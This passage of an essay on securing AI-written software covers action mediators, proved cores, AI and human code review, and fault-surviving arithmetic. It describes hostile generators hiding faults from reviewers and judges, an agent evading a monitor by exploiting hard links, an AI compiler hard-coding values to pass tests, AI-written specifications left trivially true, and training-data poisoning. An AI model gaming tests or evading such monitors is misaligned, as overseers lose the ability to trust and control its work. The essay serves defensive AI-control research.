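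Tether checks whether an effect is permitted, while the mediator for drivers is supposed to check whether it is the effect somebody asked for. If a program may write to both block 100 and block 200, a permission check can't catch it writing to the wrong one. Sapien, a policy engine from Google, comes closer to comparing effects with requests. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that a separate AI model turns each user's request into a policy before the agent starts. If the user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list last week's transactions, and may then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in that list.

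These policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks in one benchmark and 62–85% in another with longer tasks, even when the agent was completely hijacked. Tiffany and colleagues assume that the model writing the policies is not compromised, so an operator who suspects the generator can't let it write them.

Judging effects one at a time can also miss harm that results from a combination of steps. An agent may read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and send the summary to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but together they could leak the key. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a system that holds outgoing messages in an outbox until it can examine the steps together. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in their test, while their adaptations of existing defences stopped 14.

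An operator can sometimes avoid the problem by making effects reversible. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) presents a prototype in which an AI agent repairs the programs that process a company's data. The agent's code writes only to a separate branch of the data, and a function written by the data's owner determines whether the branch may replace the live version. The owner can also restore an earlier version. The paper demonstrates the approach but doesn't measure it systematically. The approach would leave fewer effects that need a mediator, though it wouldn't help with a payment to an outside bank.

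### Should the mediator be the verified core?

A mistake in `validate` could let through any of the writes that the mediator is meant to block. Hu and colleagues propose that people write the mediator by hand, which guards against a hostile author but not against ordinary bugs.

The function is a very good candidate for proof. It is pure, its requirements are precise, a fault in it would do serious harm, and it rarely changes. The mediator stays the same when the driver changes, so a new version of the driver doesn't need a new proof.

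*Containment Verification* shows that this is feasible on a small scale. It treats the AI as a procedure that can return any action of four kinds. Dafny proofs establish that, whatever the AI returns, the surrounding program reads files only in one folder, calls only listed tools and stops after a fixed number of steps. Hu and colleagues list this work among mediators that assume an honest generator. That seems to be a mistake, since the theorem covers every action the AI could choose. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) has a similar theorem, which assumes only that the monitor intercepts every effect and identifies it correctly.

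How much a proved mediator restricts the agent depends on the interface it guards. If one of the listed tools is a general command line, the theorem still holds, but the agent can do almost anything through that tool. The specification can also be flawed. In *Containment Verification*, AI models wrote the specifications, and in some runs they could see the program first. Where the program didn't fit the standard template, the AI left one of the template's fields empty, which made a safety condition trivially true. Dafny and three automatic checks designed to catch bad specifications all accepted the result.

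Proofs also tend to cover only the monitor's decision, not the code that identifies an effect beforehand and performs it afterwards. Tether's policy language and benchmark policy have Lean proofs, but Sistla and colleagues could only test the part that works out what a command did. They told an AI agent to get past the monitor, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which overlooked hard links (second names for the same file). After repairs the rate fell to zero, though they tested only ten tasks. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) goes further than most by verifying the decision code that actually runs in two of its monitors, but it still lists two axioms that operators must take on trust.

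For the payment service, the mediator and the core would nearly merge, because the mediator has to repeat the calculation in `transfer` to check a proposed payment. The simplest design is to send the request directly to the core and have the mediator carry out the core's decision, so that the shell never proposes an amount. An AI model could write the decision code in both the mediator and the core, as long as the code passed the proof gate. People would still have to check the few lines that communicate with the bank.

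### Effects with nothing to compare them with

Most of what a shell puts on a screen has no specification. The mediator can make sure a page shows the right balance in a particular box, but no rule determines whether the page as a whole is misleading. The page could show "payment cancelled" above a correct balance while the payment goes ahead.

Written messages raise the same difficulty. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of whether an email faithfully summarises a document, and Sapien handles such questions by asking an AI judge for a yes or no. Ray shows that this weakens the guarantee, because a gate with a fallible judge has to trade missed violations against false alarms, and the information available limits how good that trade-off can be. The operator can estimate the error rates from ordinary messages, but those estimates no longer hold if an adversarial generator words its messages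 to fool the judge.

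## Monitoring the shell by models, repeated sampling and people

A mediator can block a payment that nobody requested, but it can't detect when a report adds up the wrong column or a page misleads the customer. To find faults like these, the operator has to examine the shell's code and behavior.

An operator can monitor the shell in three ways. In trusted-model review, a model that the operator assumes to be honest reads each change and rates how suspicious it looks. This works only if the fault is visible in what the model reads and the model is capable enough to recognise it. In resampling, the operator asks the generator for more versions of the same code and compares them, assuming that they don't all contain the same mistake. In human review, a person reads the change, and the operator assumes that this person has enough time and knowledge of the system to notice a fault.

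### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Suppose the reviewing model gives each change a score from 0 to 100. The operator sets a threshold, sends every change that scores above it to a person, and merges the rest. The detection rate *d* is the share of bad changes that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of good changes that do. If *B* of *N* changes are bad, then

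$$\text{flags} = dB + f(N - B)$$

If 10 of 1,000 changes to the payment service's shell are bad, a reviewer that detects 70% of bad changes and wrongly flags 5% of good ones will flag 7 of the bad changes and about 50 of the 990 good ones. People therefore receive about 57 flagged changes, 7 of which are bad, and the other 3 bad changes enter the program without a person reading them.

Only one flag in eight is correct because good changes outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. With a better generator, an even smaller share of flags is correct. If only one change in 1,000 is bad, the same reviewer still raises about 51 flags per 1,000 changes, and people who have found nothing in the last 50 flags will probably read the next one less carefully.

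A lower threshold catches more bad changes but takes more of people's time. Suppose the reviewer's scores give these results at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Bad changes flagged, out of 10 | Good changes flagged, out of 990 | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 198 | 207 | 4% |
| 60 | 7 | 50 | 57 | 12% |
| 85 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25% |

A team with time to read 20 changes has to set the threshold at 85 and let half of the bad changes through. Lowering it to 30 would catch four more, but somebody would have to read another 187 changes. Since most flags are false alarms, a team that can read only 2% of all changes can't let the false-alarm rate rise much above 2%. The scores are still worth having, because a team that picked 20 changes at random would expect to find 0.2 bad ones instead of 5.

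### What AI reviewers find

To measure a detection rate, researchers need changes with known faults. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed, and another 800 from one large company's private code. The reviewing agents could explore the whole project, and nobody told them there was a bug. An agent succeeded if the bug was among its top five comments, a limit meant to reflect how much a busy developer will read. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test of the same kind on 174 changes to Python projects, with eight agents and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist.

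Every change in those two tests contains a fault, so neither gives a false-alarm rate. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test on AI-written scientific code that does give one, because its developers planted faults in some changes and mixed in 69 sound ones. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports how many comments were right, but it comes from the makers of one of the tools it compares, so its ranking deserves some suspicion.

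| Reviewer | Known faults found | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.9%, in its top five comments | No sound changes in the test | Yang and colleagues |
| Best of eight agents | About 33% | No sound changes in the test | Pereira and colleagues |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | No sound changes in the test, but 78% of comments were useful | Pereira and colleagues |
| Eight models on planted faults | 31 to 46 of 47 | 0 to 40 of 69 sound changes rejected | *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* |
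| Claude Code, at its highest detection | 28.9% | 7% of comments were right | *OpenCodeReview* |
| OpenCodeReview, best configuration | 20.0% | 34% of comments were right | *OpenCodeReview* |

Some of the difference between 72% and 33% comes from the models tested. Pereira and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller models. On the other benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found 47.7% of the bugs, and Opus 5 reached 71.9% in July. Opus 5.5 has come out since, so today's best figure is probably higher. But agents did up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to that code having more bugs that can't be found without knowing the rest of the project. The models may also have seen the public projects during training. Like the private code, a new AI-written application won't have been in the training data, so an operator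 should probably plan for a detection rate well below 72%.

The test on scientific code shows the trade-off between detection and false alarms. Its developers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught 46 of the 47 faults but also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes. At those rates, the 1,000 changes in the example above would produce about 584 flags, and people would read more than half of the code. At least one other model rejected no sound changes and, as every model did, caught at least 31 of the faults, or about two thirds. Because the test included only 69 sound changes, that model's true false-alarm rate could still be around 4%, so 70% detection with 5% false alarms looks realistic for code of this kind.

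An operator can also move the threshold by accident. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether short programs met their requirements. Asking it to explain its verdict as well cut the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. Somebody who counted only the faulty programs would have thought the new prompt was better. GPT-4o is an old model, but it is still sensible to remeasure both rates after every change of prompt or model, using planted faults and sound changes from one's own code.

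Developers' satisfaction with a reviewer is a poor substitute for measuring how many faults it misses. Gemini Code Assist's comments were mostly useful, but it missed more than 90% of faults. Comments from other tools can be less useful. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the comments from CodeRabbit, another commercial reviewer, and accepted 36.4%.

A trusted model is often weaker than the generator, because operators may have better reasons to trust an older or smaller one. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 suggests that an operator who trusts only the older model would catch about five of ten bad changes instead of seven. More thorough prompting can recover some of the loss. GPT-5-mini found as many faults as the larger GPT-5.2 when both had to criticise and revise their own reviews, although fewer of its comments were useful. Yang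 and colleagues gained up to 5.8% by prompting agents to explore the project more, which raised the cost by 10%. Using several agents gained 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

All of these detection rates are for faults that nobody was trying to hide, so they don't carry over to an adversarial generator, which would choose faults that are hard to see. Yang and colleagues found cases in which agents believed a misleading description of the change or a misleading code comment. The generator writes both, so it seems wise to give the reviewing model the original requirement and the code without the generator's explanations.

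### What extra versions buy

Suppose a version of some function is wrong with probability *p* = 0.1, and three versions fail independently. A majority vote fails if two or three of them are wrong:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028$$

Voting among three versions reduces the fault rate from 10% to 2.8% if they fail independently. If they always fail together, the rate stays at 10%. If they behave like copies of one another on half of the tasks and independently on the other half, the rate is 6.4%.

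The operator can also send the code to a person whenever two versions give different results. In the earlier example, where 1% of changes are bad, independent second versions would produce about 20 flags per 1,000 changes, half of them right, and both versions would be wrong only once in 10,000 changes. The model reviewer raised 57 flags and missed three bad changes, so comparing versions would work far better if they really were independent.

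Repeated sampling also needs comparable results. Two versions of a database adapter should leave the same balances in a test database, and two versions of a routine that reads bank statements should return the same list of payments. But two web pages can differ in many harmless ways, so for most of the user interface a disagreement carries almost no information.

### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested independence on programs written by people in the 1980s. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more.

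Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, gave the right answer on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

One of the shared faults concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0° if the other two points lie in the same direction and 180° if they lie in opposite directions. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson say that the case is easy to overlook and that the specification didn't cause the mistake. The shared faults they analysed all occurred at both universities, so differences between the universities don't explain them. About half of all faults involved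 two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson had studied one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines, so they concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the formula predicts, not that the method never works. Engineers were already using disagreement between programs as an alarm. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On a Swedish railway, the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

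In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the old specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 tests, and 27 of those then passed a million more. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Writing the program in another language often didn't help. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

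Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. The program has to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle containing all three has a radius of 5. The agents' programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which has a radius of 13 because the points are nearly in a line. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but these programs would give the wrong result.

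Majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, which Ron and colleagues regard as clear evidence for the method. The average somewhat overstates the benefit, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of all the failures, and any two sound programs outvote it. Voting did help, since 68% of the possible groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The remaining groups still failed about 416 times on average, because voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

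Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used many more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*: 224 contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. Voting among three versions gave 43% of the improvement it would have given if the versions failed independently, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. If the same shares applied to the 10% fault rate above, voting would reduce it to about 6.9% with mixed models and 8.1% with a single model, compared with 2.8% if failures were independent.

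Nogueira and colleagues also asked the models for unconventional solutions, but this barely changed which tests they failed. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. An operator who wants the mistakes to differ should therefore use different models and not expect much from varying the prompts. The models in the study were mostly small or more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

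It isn't clear whether stronger models make more distinct or more similar errors. Nogueira and colleagues studied code and found that strong models' failure patterns are more distinct from those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, but it compared answers to test questions, not programs. The code study is more relevant here, but it covers 12 models, while the other compared hundreds.

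Correlated errors are also a problem for an operator who wants several AI reviewers to vote on a change. No large study seems to have measured this for code review, but results from other subjects are discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A second reviewer that misses most of the same problems as the first will find far fewer additional ones than an independent reviewer would, at the same cost.

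Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment could justify assuming that versions of extremely reliable software fail independently. Confirming that two versions fail together no more than once in a billion runs, for example, would take billions of runs.

The assumption that versions fail independently applies only to accidental faults. An adversarial generator that writes every version can put the same fault into all of them, so the versions will agree. Comparing its code with a version written by a trusted model avoids this, provided the trusted model is good enough to write the code.

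### People as reviewers

Changes flagged by models or comparisons go to people, whose time is the scarcest resource. In a study of 802 developers at one company, He and colleagues found that the number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, doubling the load on each reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, so most of the additional reviewing left no written evidence that anyone had thought about the code.

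AI-written changes also took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from waiting or slower reading rather than from repairs. Late in the study, the company began to allow some changes to be merged with only an AI reviewer's approval.

Surveys are consistent with this. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers described fatigue and shallow or missing reviews, and those who used AI reviewers reported no less trouble keeping up. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one.

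Researchers have measured human reviewers' workload much better than their detection rate, but the bugs that Yang and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison with AI. Reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before merging. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs they had missed but failed to find about a fifth of those they had caught, so replacing reviewers with the model would let through some bugs that the existing process catches.

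Reading an AI review doesn't automatically make people better reviewers. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to report more minor faults but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. The experts' attention shifted to whatever the AI mentioned.

People work faster when they have one specific claim to check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes a company whose developers judged warnings from an automatic bug finder. With an AI model's explanation beside each warning, the average time per warning fell from about ten minutes to about three. If explanations sped up the review of shell code flags as much, a team that can read 20 flags at ten minutes each could read 66 in the same time. It could then lower the threshold in the earlier example from 85 to 60 and catch seven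 bad changes instead of five.

A test that fails because of the fault is an even better explanation, since it takes seconds to run and a reviewer usually can't produce one for a false alarm. Current reviewers rarely supply such tests. *Archer* (2026), which presents a rival prototype, tested four commercial tools on faulty compiler changes. Most of their reports were about superficial matters such as style, and few contained anything runnable. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. An operator could require a failing test with each flag where one is possible, and reserve human reading for faults that no test can express.

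People are an imperfect standard too. Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers label the same 60 review comments, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 48% to 75%.

### Matching the check to the fault

Tests, types and static analysis are much cheaper than any reviewer, so they should run first. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, three basic tests per problem eliminated 40.8% of the AI-written solutions. But tests often miss rare faults. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million will pass 200 random tests 92% of the time, which is how the circle mistake got through Ron and colleagues' entry test.

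Types stop a program from using one kind of value in place of another. If account numbers and amounts of money have separate types, a program that passes one in place of the other won't compile. One of Knight and Leveson's students made a similar mistake that types would not have caught, writing `y[i]` where the program needed `y[j]`. Both are ordinary coordinates, so the program compiled, but it failed 1,297 times in a million tests.

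Another student forgot to set a function's result on one of the paths through it. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, is very good at finding this kind of omission, but it usually produces many false warnings. At the company with the bug finder, the best AI filter classified 93–94% of the warnings correctly, but it kept less than 90% of the genuine ones, which was the company's target. A filter also can't find a bug that the analyser missed.

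Some code is wrong only because of a fact that isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted five faults of this kind, one per function. For example, an insurance calculation divided the annual premium by 365 when the industry's rule is to count the actual days. AI reviewers found between 0% and 100% of the faults, depending on the model and on how many clues the code contained. Five functions are far too few for a reliable average, but it is clear enough that reviewers missed faults because the code lacked the relevant fact, and a stronger model wouldn't change that. Someone who knows the rule has to write it down, and then a test can enforce it.

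In the payment service, an operator might divide the work like this:

| Fault in the shell | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|
| The adapter saves a balance under the wrong account | A test that saves balances and loads them again |
| The code passes a customer number where an account number belongs | Types |
| The page inserts a customer's name without escaping it | Static analysis |
| The adapter ignores a database error and reports success | A trusted model |
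| The import routine misreads one kind of bank statement | Comparison of versions from different models |
| Interest in a leap year follows the wrong banking convention | A person who knows the convention, then a test |
| The page shows "payment cancelled" while the payment goes ahead | A person using the page |

The ignored error goes to the trusted model because the whole fault is visible in a few lines. Yang and colleagues found that agents were less effective on large changes that mix several kinds of work, and on bugs that depend on code elsewhere. An operator can make the model's task easier by requiring the generator to submit small, single-purpose changes.

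Most of this division assumes a generator that makes honest mistakes. An adversarial generator can avoid the faults in the left-hand column and write something that no reviewer would think to look for. Fixed rules about what the shell may contain are more useful against it than scores. Static analysis can reject any use of the database library outside the adapter, and any code that generates and runs new code at runtime. These rules apply however harmless a change looks, so disguising it doesn't help the generator, and a sound change that breaks a rule is usually easy to rewrite. The rules also leave reviewers with a smaller and simpler shell to read. The rules can't show whether the adapter uses the database correctly, but that file is short enough for a person to read in full every time it changes.

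## What the two halves guarantee together

Customers care about what the whole service does. A proof that `transfer` meets its specification does not protect them if their money can leave by some other route. To promise anything about the service, the operator has to connect the proof to the service's effects on the outside world.

### An argument in five premises

Let *P* be a property of the running payment service, such as "the bank receives an instruction to move money only if the access rules permit it and the balance covers it". The operator can derive *P* from five premises:

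1. The core meets its specification as long as certain assumptions hold.
2. The interface enforces those assumptions.
3. The specification implies *P* for everything the core approves.
4. Every effect relevant to *P* passes through the core, or through a mediator that performs only what the core has approved.
5. The trusted computing base is sound, so the theorems are true of the running program.

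The core approved every instruction that reaches the bank (premise 4). The core's assumptions held each time (premise 2), so the running code did what the specification requires (premises 1 and 5). Every instruction that reaches the bank therefore satisfies *P* (premise 3).

None of the premises requires the shell to be well written or honest, so reviewing the shell adds nothing to the case for *P*. Reviewers should spend their time on properties that this argument can't establish, such as "every valid request gets paid". A shell can drop a request before the core receives it, and the argument doesn't cover this case because no effect occurs.

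Operators are never certain of all five premises, but they can add up their doubts. If $d_i$ is the probability that premise *i* is false, then

$$\Pr(\text{all five hold}) \ge 1 - (d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + d_5)$$

If the operator's doubts about the five premises were 1%, 3%, 10%, 5% and 1% (invented figures), they would add up to 20%, so the operator could be at least 80% confident in the argument. This bound holds even if the premises tend to fail together, whereas multiplying the five probabilities would assume that they are independent. Half of the doubt is about premise 3, so another review of the specification would help more than another proof checker.

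### When a premise is false

A false premise doesn't make *P* false, but it removes the reason to believe *P*.

| False premise | What becomes of *P* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The core meets its specification | A working gate rejects the code. If the gate is faulty, the core may approve anything | A build that skips its proofs |
| 2. The interface enforces the assumptions | The theorem doesn't apply to that call, and later calls start from its result | A withdrawal of −50 |
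| 3. The specification implies *P* | The core does what it should and *P* can still fail, though other proved properties survive | A specification that lets a repeated request pay twice |
| 4. Every relevant effect passes through | *P* holds for the payments the core approved and may fail for the rest | An adapter that changes balances itself |
| 5. The trusted base is sound | Every property is in doubt at once | The overflow in the Lean runtime |

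Experts can overlook a failure of premise 3 for a long time. Safe is a widely used cryptocurrency wallet whose contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) had been through formal verification and several audits. Ackee Blockchain Security's *Safe Smart Account Audit Summary* describes a flaw in a component that creates new wallets, which all of these checks had missed. An attacker could create a wallet on a user's behalf while skipping a step the user had asked for. Manually guided fuzzing exposed the flaw. The most likely explanation is that nobody had specified that the step must happen.

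Premise 5 fails less often in any one program, but a failure affects everything that depends on the premise. The bug that Trail of Bits found in Lean could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, while Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 74 closed and 9 open reports of provable contradictions in Agda, another proof assistant. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?* offers a wager that within a year an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds a flaw. The flaw could be in Lean or in the statement of the theorem, so the wager also covers premise 3.

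### A valid payment that nobody wanted

Suppose Ann opens the payment page and asks to send 80 to Ben. A hostile generator wrote the page, which instead sends the core a request to pay 80 from Ann to Mallory. Ann has logged in, the rules let her draw on her account, her balance is 100 and the request number is new, so the core approves the payment. The mediator carries it out, and the page displays "80 sent to Ben".

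Every theorem about `transfer` still holds. No balance is negative, the total hasn't changed, and the money left an account that Ann may draw on. The five premises and *P* are all true, but this payment violates a different property, that each payment is the one the customer wanted.

A better specification of the core wouldn't fix this. The core decides based only on the request, which would be identical if Ann really had wanted to pay Mallory, so it must make the same decision in both cases. Approving is wrong if Ann meant to pay Ben, and refusing is wrong if she meant to pay Mallory. Since no function of the request can be right in both cases, no proof can establish that the core's decision always matches what Ann meant.

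The core needs information that the shell can't alter, such as a signature from a separate confirmation screen. But the signature is reliable only if that screen showed the customer the correct details. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how human attackers exploited this weakness on 21 February 2025 to steal more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Bybit kept the money in a Safe wallet that required at least three authorised people to approve each transaction. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the wallet's web page. The page showed the signers a routine transfer, but the transaction they approved contained a malicious change to the wallet's contract.

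The wallet followed its rule, since enough authorised people had signed. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation reports that outside investigators found no vulnerability in the contracts or in the web page's source code. The attackers apparently altered only the copy of the page that users received, in which case a reviewer who read the source would have found nothing wrong. Reviewing a shell helps only if the operator also makes sure that the reviewed code is the code that runs.

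Certora's *Safe v1.5.0* (2025) records a formal verification and audit of one version of Safe's contracts. That work ended about five weeks before the Bybit theft. Whether or not Bybit used that version, a proof that a wallet follows its signers' instructions doesn't help when somebody has deceived the signers.

Bybit's three signers probably all relied on one interface, according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), so their signatures were not independent checks, and one altered page was enough to mislead them all.

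### Limiting the damage from inside the core

Even when the core can't distinguish a wanted payment from an unwanted one, it can limit the loss. Trail of Bits suggests adding contracts that delay large transfers or restrict their destinations. The payment service could similarly cap payouts at 500 per customer per day and hold any payment to a new recipient for 24 hours. Both rules depend only on the request, past payments and the time, so the generator can prove that the core follows them.

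A pure function has no clock, so the mediator has to supply the date. If the shell supplied it, a hostile shell could give every request a new day's date. The delay helps only if Ann learns of the payment through something the shell doesn't control, such as a text message from the bank. With 10,000 customers, a limit of 500 each still allows losses of 5 million a day, so the service also needs an overall limit.

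For any property, the operator can ask whether a hostile shell could break it by giving the core false information, withholding requests or misusing the results. The answers below assume that the five premises hold and that the shell can't change the stored balances.

| Property of the payment service | Can a hostile shell break it? |
|---|---|
| No balance is negative | No |
| The total changes only when money enters or leaves the service | No |
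| Each request number pays at most once | No |
| No customer pays out more than 500 a day | No, if the mediator supplies the date |
| Only people with permission can spend from an account | Yes, by giving the core the wrong user's name |
| The payment goes to the person the customer chose | Yes, by altering the request |
| Every valid request gets paid | Yes, by dropping it |
| The customer sees the true balance | Yes, by displaying another number |
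| Strangers can't find out the balance | Yes, if it can send data to them |

The core can secure the first three properties by itself, and the fourth if the mediator supplies the date. The operator can sometimes secure another property by adding a small trusted component. For example, a trusted login component could report the user's identity directly to the core, so the shell could no longer give the core the wrong identity. But each addition enlarges the trusted computing base, and after enough of them the operator is trusting most of the shell again. Reviewers of the shell should concentrate on the remaining "yes" answers.

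### How many faults survive

A rough calculation shows how the two halves share the work. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a program would contain 100 faults if nobody checked it, 60 of them in the core and 40 in the shell. The proof gate stops most of the core's faults, but 12% slip through weak specifications. Review misses 30% of the faults in the shell. The number that survive is

$$60 \times 0.12 + 40 \times 0.30 = 7.2 + 12 = 19.2$$

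If the operator had reviewed the whole program and proved nothing, and review missed the same 30% everywhere, 30 faults would have survived.

If the core contains *c* faults, weak specifications let through a share *w* of them, and review misses a share *m* of faults, the split removes *c*(*m* − *w*) more faults than review alone, here 60 × 0.18 = 10.8. Unlike an honest generator, an adversarial one can usefully control *c*. If it puts all 100 faults in the shell, *c* is zero and the proofs catch none of them, so 30 faults survive, the same number as with review alone.

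The interface can change that. Suppose contracts and a mediator make 80 of the 100 shell faults harmless, because the shell can no longer perform the effects those faults need to cause harm. Review then has only 20 faults to catch and misses 6.

| Scenario (invented numbers) | Surviving faults |
|---|---|
| Review alone | 30 |
| Split, honest generator | 19.2 |
| The same, with perfect specifications | 12 |
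| The same, with weak specifications but review that misses only 15% | 13.2 |
| Split, adversary puts every fault in the shell | 30 |
| The same, with an interface that makes 80 faults harmless | 6 |

The 12% figure is at least the right order of magnitude. In experiments by Vempaty and colleagues, 11% to 15% of fully verified samples failed hidden tests, though that is a share of programs, not faults.

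The 30% miss rate is too optimistic in the adversarial rows, because a hostile generator would choose faults that reviewers tend to miss. If review missed 80% of them, 80 faults would survive without the interface and 16 with it, so the interface would stop even more faults than at the original rate. The number of surviving faults is also a poor measure of safety against an adversary, who may need only one. A generator that plants ten faults will almost certainly have at least one caught, but a generator that plants a single fault escapes review 30% of the time even at the original rate.

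### De Moura's verified stack

De Moura wants to verify much more than a core. He wants AI to help rebuild the critical software stack with proofs, including cryptography, basic libraries, storage engines, parsers and compilers. The first phase would verify existing code with Lean, and the second would build replacements in Lean. For example, a verified version of the SQLite database would come with a proof that a crash during a write can't corrupt the data, and programmers who used it could rely on that proof. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes a similar ambition, with verified compilers and operating systems whose guarantees still hold when code is translated down to the hardware.

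For the payment service, this would replace some assumptions with proofs. The operator currently has to trust that the database saves balances atomically and that the compiler preserves the core's meaning.

De Moura argues against relying on tests because a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy. His example is the AI-written C compiler, which hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. He also warns that an attacker could poison a model's training data to plant subtle vulnerabilities in every program the model writes.

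The traditional objection to formal verification was that it took too much work. In The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, de Moura says that verifying a program used to take about ten times as long as writing it, and that people then had to repair the proofs whenever the program changed. He thinks AI now removes most of this work, though people will always have to say what they want.

In the same interview, he explains that Lean would be hard to specify fully because its requirements keep changing. Users keep asking for changes to how its simplifier works, for instance. He doesn't think this is a serious problem, because users have to trust only the kernel. Lean is a large program without a full specification, built around a small part that everything depends on. This is close to a core and a shell, although the official kernel has no correctness proof yet.

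### Replies to de Moura

De Moura claims that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". In a thread about his essay on the forum Lobsters, a commenter objects that two proved components can each satisfy their own properties and together violate a global one. The commenter calls this one of the most common ways verified code fails in production and refers to examples collected by the researcher Pamela Zave.

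Suppose a shop has two components, one for refunds and one for cancellations, each proved never to pay back more than the price of the order. A customer who paid 80 is refunded 80, then cancels the order and receives another 80. Both theorems hold, but together the components have paid back 160.

Another reader in the thread defends de Moura by pointing to the word "shared". The two components could have a common specification about the total repaid on an order, and each would then have to prove that it preserves

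$$\text{repaid} \le \text{price}$$

Nobody can prove this about the cancellation component unless it first checks what the customer has already received. So composition works if somebody writes down the global property and requires every component that affects it to preserve it. People still have to find that property, because the theorems about the separate components don't supply it. In a split program, this condition is premise 3, and premise 4 ensures that no third component also pays refunds.

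A commenter in the Hacker News thread *When AI writes the software, who verifies it?*, started by todsacerdoti, makes the more basic objection that verification needs an existing definition of "correct", which genuinely new software doesn't have. De Moura's best evidence, the translated compression library lean-zip, had an old and precise standard to follow. His suggestion of using a slow, simple program as the specification helps when people know what answer they want and only the fast method is hard to get right, but it helps less when they need to try the product to find out what they want.

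The dispute over lean-zip is mostly about which premise failed. In *Lean*, the slides for a talk, de Moura (2026) summarises the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." This is an overstatement, because the theorem covers only inputs smaller than a gigabyte. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* answered his claims with a weekend of fuzzing that exposed faults in an unproved parser and in the Lean runtime. When the computer scientist John Regehr described the faults as real problems in verified code, Weissenbacher (2026) replied that they were in the parts without a proof. Weissenbacher is right about where the faults were, and their location is good evidence for premise 1. But an operator whose server crashes on a malicious archive needs the other premises to hold too.

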